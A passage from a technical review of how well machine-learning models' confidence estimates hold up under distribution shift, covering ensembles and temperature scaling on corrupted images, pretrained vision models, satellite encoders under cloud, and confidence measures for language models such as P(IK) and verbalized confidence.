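Ensembles had the highest coverage on the harder datasets. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, their prediction sets contained the correct label 92% of the time, compared with 88% for temperature scaling. Both methods' sets averaged about 105 classes, so the ensembles' higher coverage didn't come from larger sets. No method kept its coverage at 95% under corruption on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

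SVI was hard to train on larger problems. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues gave distributions to the weights of only one layer in each block of the ResNet, removed the standard batch normalisation, and carefully tuned the starting values. The resulting model was better calibrated than plain softmax but worse than dropout or ensembles. They could not get SVI to work well on ImageNet or with the LSTM.

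A year later, Krishnan and Tickoo managed to train SVI on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, using priors and starting values estimated from data. They also added a loss term that penalises confident errors and uncertain correct answers. Under stronger corruption, this version had a lower ECE than the 2019 ensembles and similar accuracy. SVI's poor results in 2019 were therefore due more to the difficulty of training it than to a limit of the method.

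### Text, advertising and foreign inputs

The newsgroup classifier was right about 95% of the time on messages from the ten groups it was trained on. Only the ensembles gave consistently more spread-out probabilities to messages from the other ten groups, and they had the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on those messages. The last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than plain softmax, especially on the sentences from the general text collection.

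The task in the advertising data is to predict whether someone will click on an ad, which happens about a quarter of the time. Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

| Method | Median ECE | Median Brier score | Upper quartile of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.097 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
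| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.373 | 0.393 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.366 | 0.395 |
| SVI | 0.254 | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the category values were random. Ensembles ranked only in the middle on ECE. All the methods did poorly in absolute terms. A forecaster that gave every advertisement a 25% chance of a click would have a Brier score of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is better than the median for plain softmax and barely worse than the median for dropout. The SVI scores are close to those of a model that always predicts "no click" with near certainty.

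Temperature scaling made calibration worse here, possibly because the network was underconfident after training for a single pass over the data. In that case, the fitted temperature would be below 1 and would raise confidence on the shifted data too.

Ensembles had less of an advantage on inputs from outside the training classes. With most methods, a digit classifier was highly confident when given letters. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Krishnan and Tickoo measured how well the spread of the predicted probabilities distinguished house numbers from ordinary test photographs. The AUROC for this task was 0.967 for temperature scaling, 0.965 for plain softmax, 0.958 for the ensembles and 0.915 for dropout. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Any prediction on those sequences counted as an error.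 Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose five networks each classify a photograph of a cat as "cat", "dog" or "fox". Every network gives its top class a probability of 0.90 and each of the other two 0.05.

| Photograph | Top classes of the five networks | Average confidence of the networks | Ensemble's prediction and confidence |
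|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Five "cat" | 0.90 | "Cat", 0.90 |
| Distorted | Three "cat", one "dog", one "fox" | 0.90 | "Cat", 0.56 |
| Misleading | Five "dog" | 0.90 | "Dog", 0.90 |

For the distorted photograph, the average probability of "cat" is (3 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.56. In general, an ensemble's confidence can never be higher than the average confidence of its members:

$$\max_k \bar q_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k q_k^{(m)}$$

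The two sides are equal only if all members share a top choice. Averaging therefore lowers confidence on the distorted photograph but not on the clear one. Temperature scaling could not do this, because each network's own probabilities have the same shape for both photographs.

Disagreement is useful because it tends to grow as inputs become less familiar. Training pushes every member towards the correct labels on the training data, but away from that data the predictions depend more on each network's random starting weights. Şuteu and Şerban use this reasoning to explain a weakness of ensembles whose members share most of their weights to save computation. These members can weight features differently, but they can't extract different features from an input. The ensembles of this kind that they built from pretrained image models were well calibrated on corrupted photographs but generally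 weaker at detecting photographs foreign to the training data. The same argument may explain why the last-layer methods did badly in the 2019 comparison, since they vary only how the final layer uses a fixed set of features.

Averaging doesn't help with the misleading photograph, because all five networks make the same mistake. Networks with the same design and training data can easily learn the same misleading cue. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on black bears and sloth bears that comes to rely on the sloth bear's shaggy mane, which brown bears and polar bears lack.

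Kumar and colleagues averaged an ordinary model with a second one trained to avoid such cues. Across eleven natural shifts, the pair was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the ordinary model and 72.3% for the second. Averaging worked when the cue was missing or weaker in the new data. When the cue pointed to the wrong class, the pair's accuracy was between those of its two members. An ensemble of ordinary networks would have no member trained to avoid the cue. Repeated runs of one AI agent are loosely comparable to an ensemble, but they are further limited because they all use the same weights.

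### When an ensemble is less well calibrated than its members

Lower confidence improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. Suppose that each member of an ensemble is right 80% of the time and has an average confidence of 0.90. Averaging their predictions might raise accuracy to 84% and lower confidence to 0.85, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 1. If the members were calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.80, averaging might also raise accuracy to 84% but lower confidence to 0.75. The ensemble would then be underconfident by 9 points.

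*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports this effect on several image datasets and finds that Monte Carlo dropout also makes predictions less confident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) shows in theory that averaging calibrated members gives an underconfident ensemble, and confirms it with networks trained on CIFAR-100. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, the ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all their members.

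Predictions can improve even when ECE gets worse. An ensemble's negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, is never worse than its members' average, and it is strictly better when they disagree about the probability of the correct class. The Brier score has the same property. The El Niño ensembles were still well calibrated in absolute terms, and averaging generally improved accuracy.

These findings fit the 2019 results. The ensembles had their largest lead under strong corruption, which makes single networks very overconfident. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where single networks are less overconfident, temperature scaling and dropout had a lower ECE than the ensembles.

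The usual remedy is to calibrate the ensemble as a whole. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares fitting a separate temperature for each member with fitting one shared temperature to optimize the averaged prediction. Either method can change the ensemble's answer as well as its confidence, because the predictions are averaged after they are scaled. If the ensemble is underconfident on familiar data, the shared temperature will be below 1. This also raises the ensemble's confidence on unfamiliar data, which may make its calibration worse under shift.

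### How many networks, and whether one large network would do

Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five members, although Ovadia and colleagues saw small further gains up to 50. To test whether ensembles did better only because ten networks have more capacity than one, they doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

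Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion. They compared ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy and found that a single network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. An ensemble's performance on shifted data depended strongly on its performance on familiar data, and greater disagreement among its members did not meaningfully improve its uncertainty estimates on shifted data. Both results can be true, because a network with twice as many filters may still be less accurate than ten networks together. One increase in size was not enough in the 2019 test, but a larger one might have been.

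Experiments by Şuteu and Şerban also suggest that ensemble members need not be fully separate. On CIFAR-100, they trained four members that shared everything except their output layers and their normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. With a wide ResNet under the strongest corruption, this ensemble had an ECE of 0.065 and an accuracy of 52.6%. Four separate networks, with about four times as many parameters in total, had an ECE of 0.167 and an accuracy of 49.0%. With a 50-layer ResNet, the ECEs were much closer, at 0.202 for the shared ensemble and 0.221 for the separate networks, and the separate networks were slightly more accurate.

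Ensembles still have a practical advantage because a developer can make one by running any training recipe several times, without designing a larger network. Ensembling also improves calibration in pretrained image models. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, an ensemble of four fine-tuned copies had an ECE of 0.171, compared with 0.236 for a single copy.

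## Calibration of pretrained image models under shift, 2021 to 2026

The networks in the 2019 comparison learned their tasks from scratch. Developers of image classifiers now usually start with a pretrained model, which has already learned general visual features from a large collection of images, and fine-tune it on their own task. Pretrained models tend to be more accurate under shift, and early measurements suggested that better models might also solve the calibration problem. Later studies found that the calibration benefit depends on the task and on whether a model is overconfident or underconfident to begin with.

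### Slower decay in newer models

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks were less well calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that this trend had not continued. Two recent families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets depend on. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the ECE of these two families rose more slowly than that of older families, with or without temperature scaling.

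The larger models in most families had a slightly higher ECE than the smaller ones on ordinary photographs, but larger models usually had a lower ECE on heavily corrupted photographs.

The advantage extended to natural shifts, such as drawings and sculptures of the ImageNet classes. Classifiers that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ordinary photographs were generally also unbeaten on the shifted images. Minderer and colleagues concluded that designing models to perform well on familiar data would probably improve their calibration on unfamiliar data too.

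One study tested whether the amount of pretraining data could account for the differences in calibration between model families. It compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the smallest ResNet had an ECE on ordinary photographs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. Architecture therefore seemed a likelier cause, although the differences were not fully explained.

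Accuracy also mattered more than small differences in calibration when a classifier could refer uncertain images to a person. A larger ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. The larger model had the lower total cost at every combination of error cost and referral rate tested.

### Underconfident models that improve under shift

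*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer. The newer models were more accurate on ImageNet but had a higher ECE because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021.

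Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 19 types of corruption at five strengths. Both the older and newer models became less accurate as the corruption got stronger. The older models' ECE rose, as in 2019, but the newer models' ECE fell.

The same difference appeared on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. The newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ordinary ImageNet, while the older models' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. On ImageNet-A, a much harder set, the newer models' ECE stayed about the same and the older models' rose sharply. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ResNet-50, however, because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

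Temperature scaling sometimes worsened the newer models' calibration under shift. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth corruption strength and by 0.034 at the fifth. Three corrections more flexible than temperature scaling also worsened EVA's calibration at those strengths. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. For the ResNet and the ViT, it improved calibration on both sets.

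### How shift cancels underconfidence

Shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. This widens the gap between the two in an overconfident model, but in an underconfident model it first narrows the gap and then, as the shift grows, makes the model overconfident. The invented figures below illustrate the effect for a model that starts 9 points underconfident. For simplicity, the correction adds 9 points to its confidence everywhere.

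| Corruption | Accuracy | Original confidence | Gap | Corrected confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Mild | 74% | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.79 | +0.05 |
| Moderate | 62% | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.71 | +0.09 |
| Severe | 45% | 0.53 | +0.08 | 0.62 | +0.17 |

Let $u$ be the model's initial underconfidence and $d$ the amount by which shift raises confidence relative to accuracy. The size of the gap is $|d-u|$ without the correction and $d$ with it. The uncorrected model is therefore better calibrated whenever

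$$d>\frac{u}{2}$$

In the table, $u/2$ is 0.045, so even mild corruption makes the correction harmful. A real temperature changes some confidences more than others, so the crossover is less exact.

Minderer and colleagues had already described this effect in 2021. One of the model families they tested, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on ordinary photographs, and its ECE fell as corruption increased. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with corruption, as it did for every other family.

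It was also the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain. With 5% smoothing and ten classes, the target for the correct class is 0.955 instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is 0.005 instead of 0. Minderer and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best amount depended on how strong the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength. Label smoothing lowered the networks' confidence but didn't make it more responsive to how difficult the images were.

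The offset does not explain all of the newer models' advantage in 2025. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy less in the newer models than in the older ones, and the newer models' ECE stayed lower after correction, even under severe shift. This supports the 2021 finding that some newer models are more robust, although six models are too few to identify the reason.

A developer who doesn't know how strong the shift will be can't tell in advance whether to correct an underconfident model, because its underconfidence may offset the overconfidence that shift causes. An overconfident model has no such offset, so an AI agent could benefit only if it starts out underconfident.

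### Medical images and street scenes

The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a BEiT on four datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images each: breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four. On ImageNet, the ViT had been much better calibrated than ConvNeXt before correction.

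Post-hoc calibration worked about as well on the skin images as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods. On ImageNet, more flexible corrections did better, perhaps because there were far more images to fit them on.

The researchers also applied 15 types of corruption to the skin images, including black corners and stray lettering of the kind found in clinical photographs. This time, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose the least, but ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE overall.

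Architecture alone therefore can't explain why ConvNeXt's calibration improved under shift on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues suggest that extensive pretraining on similar images was the cause. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation either, because the ViT was also pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet and still behaved like the older models. Data augmentation and regularization during training may also have contributed, but the study did not separate their effects.

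*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), an earlier study of models that label every pixel of an image, also found a limit to the benefits of newer models. It compared transformers and a ConvNeXt with older ResNet-based models, all trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The newer models were much more accurate on images from other sources, but ECE rose sharply for all of them.

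### Natural shifts in eight tasks

Artificial corruptions may be a poor guide to the changes a classifier meets in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Change in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs of living things | 17 | Different subgroups within each class |
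| Entity30 | Photographs of varied subjects | 30 | Different subgroups within each class |
| iCam | Wildlife photographs | 182 | Location and class frequencies |
| DomainNet | Photographs of objects | 345 | Sketches, paintings, clip art and other styles |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| CXR | Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients and disease rate |
| RETINA | Photographs of the retina | 5 | Equipment, country and disease rate |
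| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |

Roschewitz and colleagues combined five ways of training image models with ten post-hoc corrections. Some of the models started from random weights and others from pretrained ones such as CLIP and DINOv2.

Fine-tuned pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. Model size did not explain the difference. A ViT trained from scratch was worse calibrated than a pretrained one of the same size, and larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones.

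This is compatible with the earlier finding that the amount of pretraining had little effect. Minderer and colleagues compared different amounts of pretraining and tested the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, on shifted data and often with much smaller training sets. The CXR and RETINA shifts also changed the disease rate, so good results on them are not evidence about covariate shift alone.

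Among models trained from scratch without post-hoc calibration, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularization had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Entropy regularization adds a loss term that rewards less concentrated predictions. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination's ECE was about half that of standard training. After post-hoc calibration, however, no training loss consistently beat the standard one.

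### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

For single models, the most effective correction under shift used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures to the held-out images used for post-hoc calibration. Since no class was right for a texture, they gave each texture image an equal target probability for every class. They then fitted the temperature to the combined set in the usual way.

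In the earlier example with 100 photographs of cats, dogs and foxes, a temperature of 2 matched the classifier's confidence to its accuracy of 63%. If we add ten texture images that receive the same logits as the photographs, each with a target of one third for every class, the best temperature rises to about 2.2 and confidence in "cat" falls from 63% to 60%. The classifier is then 3 points underconfident on the original photographs, but it would be well calibrated on new photographs where its accuracy was 60%.

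This is the same offset that helped ConvNeXt and EVA, but here the developer creates it deliberately. It also has the same drawback. On several tasks, corrections that used texture images gave a much lower ECE under shift but a substantially higher one on familiar data.

On all eight tasks, the texture images improved calibration under shift for models trained from scratch, even though the textures looked nothing like X-rays or tissue slides. For fine-tuned pretrained models, temperature scaling with textures gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

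More elaborate methods added little. Energy-based calibration, which was designed to work with unrelated images, chooses a temperature for each input using a summary of its logits. Temperature scaling with the same images did at least as well. Among the models trained from scratch, the corrections did not differ significantly once all of them used the textures. Since a single temperature was enough, most of the benefit probably came from lowering confidence in general rather than from recognising unusual images. Density-aware calibration lowers confidence on inputs far from the familiar data in the network's internal representation. It helped considerably on the mammograms, but it had little effect on many other tasks and sometimes worsened calibration on the tissue slides.

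How much unrelated data to include depends on how much shift the developer expects. Roschewitz and colleagues used one texture image for every ten ordinary calibration images, which was a good compromise on most tasks. They chose this ratio after comparing others on the same eight datasets, and the best ratio varied between datasets. A developer facing an unknown shift would not have this information.

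### Satellite images under cloud

The satellite study *Beyond Accuracy* shows that a correction fitted on clear images can do little when accuracy collapses. It covers 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight learned from satellite or aerial images, seven learned from general photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features, using four datasets. They then added artificial clouds at five levels of severity.

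| Average ECE before correction | Clear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite encoders | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| General encoders | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The satellite and general encoders were almost equally accurate and well calibrated on clear images. By the third cloud level, average accuracy across all 16 encoders had fallen from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling left the satellite encoders' expected calibration error at about 0.40 and raised the general encoders' from 0.241 to 0.251. The models had little calibration error on clear images, so temperatures fitted to those images could not correct such large overconfidence on cloudy ones.

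Temperature scaling had opposite effects on some encoders, which the averages don't show. Prithvi, a satellite encoder, and Swin-Tiny, a general one, had nearly the same ECE on clear images, 0.062 and 0.064. At the third cloud level, Prithvi's was 0.59 and Swin-Tiny's only 0.09. Temperature scaling then lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066, to about 0.52, and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069, to about 0.16, probably because Prithvi was overconfident on clear images and Swin-Tiny underconfident. A large gap remained after scaling, so their opposite miscalibration on clear images explains only part of the difference between them.

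Calibration on clear images barely predicted which encoders would be well calibrated under cloud. At the third cloud level, the rank correlation between the two orderings (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding by Minderer and colleagues that the best models on ordinary photographs remained the best under shift. However, all 16 encoders had similar calibration on clear images, with an ECE between 0.020 and 0.064, whereas the 2021 study compared families that differed much more and considered accuracy and calibration together.

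The satellite encoders were also more overconfident under sensor noise and motion blur, so a lack of cloudy images in their pretraining can't be the only cause. Their features may also change too little when an image is corrupted. They generally changed less than the general encoders' features did, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Across the encoders, smaller changes in features tended to go with a larger rise in ECE. This is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had features that changed fairly little but made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

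This kind of overconfidence also makes a confidence threshold ineffective. On clear images, a user could raise accuracy by setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. As the clouds thickened, this gain in accuracy shrank towards zero because many of the wrong predictions were among the most confident.

*Beyond Accuracy* also tests a Gaussian-process classifier, which treats the function from features to classes as uncertain. This classifier roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud, but its ECE on clear images was 0.108, three times that of the linear classifier. The results come from simulated clouds and frozen encoders, and might differ if the whole network were fine-tuned.

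### The 2019 ranking of methods

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeats part of the 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. Deep ensembles again had the best accuracy and calibration on both clean and corrupted photographs, but under the strongest corruption they were right only 57.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.206. BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer resources because its members share most of their weights, behaved more like a single network.

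Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated under natural shifts than single models, whichever correction they used. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best results overall.

Applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift, while applying it to the averaged prediction often gave a lower ECE on familiar data. Averaging calibrated members tends to make the ensemble underconfident, and shift then brings it closer to calibration. Fitting the temperature after averaging removes that underconfidence, which would explain the difference.

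The same reasoning may explain why texture images, which helped single models, often worsened the calibration of ensembles. Averaging had already lowered their confidence, and the textures lowered it further. On the retina, mammogram and tissue tasks, adding textures raised the ensembles' ECE even under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each ensemble member, without unrelated images.

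Each ensemble in *Beyond Accuracy* consisted of five linear classifiers on one frozen encoder, so it had the same weakness as the last-layer methods of 2019. Ensembling lowered ECE for 11 of the 15 encoders at the third cloud level, mostly by less than 0.06, but raised it for six of the 15 at the fifth level.

Temperature scaling's ranking is less settled. In 2019 it was better calibrated than plain softmax on corrupted photographs, but that result depended on the networks being overconfident before scaling. For an underconfident model like EVA, plain softmax is better calibrated under strong shift.

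## Calibration of language models outside their tuning domain, 2020 to 2026

A language model's tuning domain is the data on which its developers fine-tuned it or fitted its confidence estimates. Most methods researchers have tried since 2020 are much better calibrated inside that domain than outside it, but the size of the gap varies widely. Shift for a language model usually means a different kind of question, so the content, the difficulty and the share of right answers all change at once, whereas researchers can shift an image classifier's inputs gradually, for example by adding more noise.

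### Fine-tuned classifiers in 2020

Early studies used small pretrained models fine-tuned as classifiers. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, each with 110 million parameters. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned the models on one dataset and tested them on both that dataset and another.

The models performed three tasks, each on a familiar dataset and then a new one. In the first, they decided whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, first in SNLI and then in MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. In the second, they identified paraphrases, first among Quora questions and then among tweets. In the third, they chose the most plausible continuation of a sentence, first in SWAG and then in HellaSWAG, which exploits the statistical biases of pretrained models.

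| RoBERTa's test data | Accuracy, ordinary training | ECE, ordinary training | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing | ECE with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 91.2% | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| MNLI (new) | 78.8% | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| Quora (familiar) | 91.1% | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| Tweets (new) | 86.7% | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.053 |
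| SWAG (familiar) | 82.5% | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.114 |
| HellaSWAG (new) | 41.7% | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on in-domain data, more than halved RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) on MNLI but hardly changed it on HellaSWAG. The fitted temperatures were between 1.10 and 1.39, whereas HellaSWAG and the tweets would have needed about 2.8.

Label smoothing made calibration worse on all the familiar data but reduced ECE on HellaSWAG from 0.119 to 0.021. The improvement looks like the offset that helped underconfident image models under strong shift. On MNLI, where accuracy fell by 12 points rather than the 41 on HellaSWAG, ordinary training with temperature scaling gave better calibration.

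The drop in accuracy is only a rough guide to the loss of calibration. RoBERTa's accuracy was 4 points lower on tweets than on Quora questions, but its ECE was four times as high. Pretraining didn't improve calibration on the tweets, where the two pretrained models and two older models without pretraining all had an ECE between 0.08 and 0.10. On HellaSWAG, however, RoBERTa's ECE was less than a third of the smallest older model's 0.404.

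### Choosing which questions to answer

Poor calibration can also worsen the ranking of answers when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying Wikipedia passage, and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions combined with 4,000 from one of five other datasets.

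At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on questions from other sources. With one confidence threshold for both, the system answered too many unfamiliar questions and declined familiar ones it would have got right. When all the questions came from one source, BERT's own confidence worked about as well as Kamath and colleagues' more elaborate method.

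That method adds a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on questions from SQuAD and from a second dataset, different from the unfamiliar one used in the test. They measured coverage, the share of questions the system can answer while maintaining a given accuracy on those answers, and averaged it over 20 pairs of datasets.

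| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, with Monte Carlo dropout | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

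Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage lengths differ greatly between the datasets, so they probably helped the calibrator distinguish between kinds of question, which is information a single temperature does not use. The second dataset helped most when it resembled the unfamiliar one. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

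Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the grading. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident TriviaQA answers that the automatic check had marked wrong. Sixty-two were valid alternatives or slightly longer or shorter versions of the expected phrase.

### Self-assessment by generative models in 2022

A generative model can word the same correct answer in many ways, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of whether the answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried two alternatives on Anthropic language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

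P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true or false. It was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but reasonably well calibrated when the prompt contained 20. The examples came from the same set of questions as the test, so this result doesn't show whether P(True) is well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

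P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it writes an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and fine-tuned the model, with an added output, to predict how many would be right. They then tested this estimate on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

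| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia still ranked the questions very well but was poorly calibrated, with a Brier score more than four times that of the model trained on all four tasks. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%.

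The model was mostly underconfident on the new tasks, whereas BERT had been overconfident. After training on four tasks, the model became overconfident on GSM8K. Even the direction of the error on a new task therefore depends on the training data.

P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article, although training had used only questions without added context. It is less clear how far P(IK) reflects the model's own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could answer. Much of the estimate may therefore have been a judgment of how hard a question is for any model.

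Verbalized confidence dates from the same year, when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to state its confidence as a percentage after each answer. The training questions were mostly addition and subtraction, and the target percentage was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type. One test set had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and the other had multiplication, division and related problems. The calibration error below is an ECE computed with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

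| Source of confidence | Several answers: Brier score | Several answers: calibration error | Multiply and divide: Brier score | Multiply and divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| One constant for all questions | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

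The questions with several answers were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% across question types, compared with 21% on the training questions. Every method underestimated GPT-3's accuracy on them, but the verbalized percentages adapted best. On multiplication and division, the verbalized percentages scored no better than a constant confidence level and worse than GPT-3's ordinary token probabilities.

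The paper's conclusion that GPT-3 stays "moderately calibrated" under shift therefore depends mainly on one of the two test sets. A separate comparison in the paper gives the verbalized percentages Brier scores of 0.290 and 0.127 on the same two sets, so minor differences in the table mean little. The questions were also all short arithmetic problems, so the shift was narrow compared with moving from trivia to programming.

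### Internal probes on new datasets

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other datasets, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations after it had processed a question but before it generated any output. The probe is the direction from the average activations for questions the model later got wrong to the average for those it got right. A new question's score depends on how far its activations lie in that direction.

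The table compares the probe with verbalized confidence and with a predictor that uses only the text of the question. It gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test data | Probe | Text-only predictor | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
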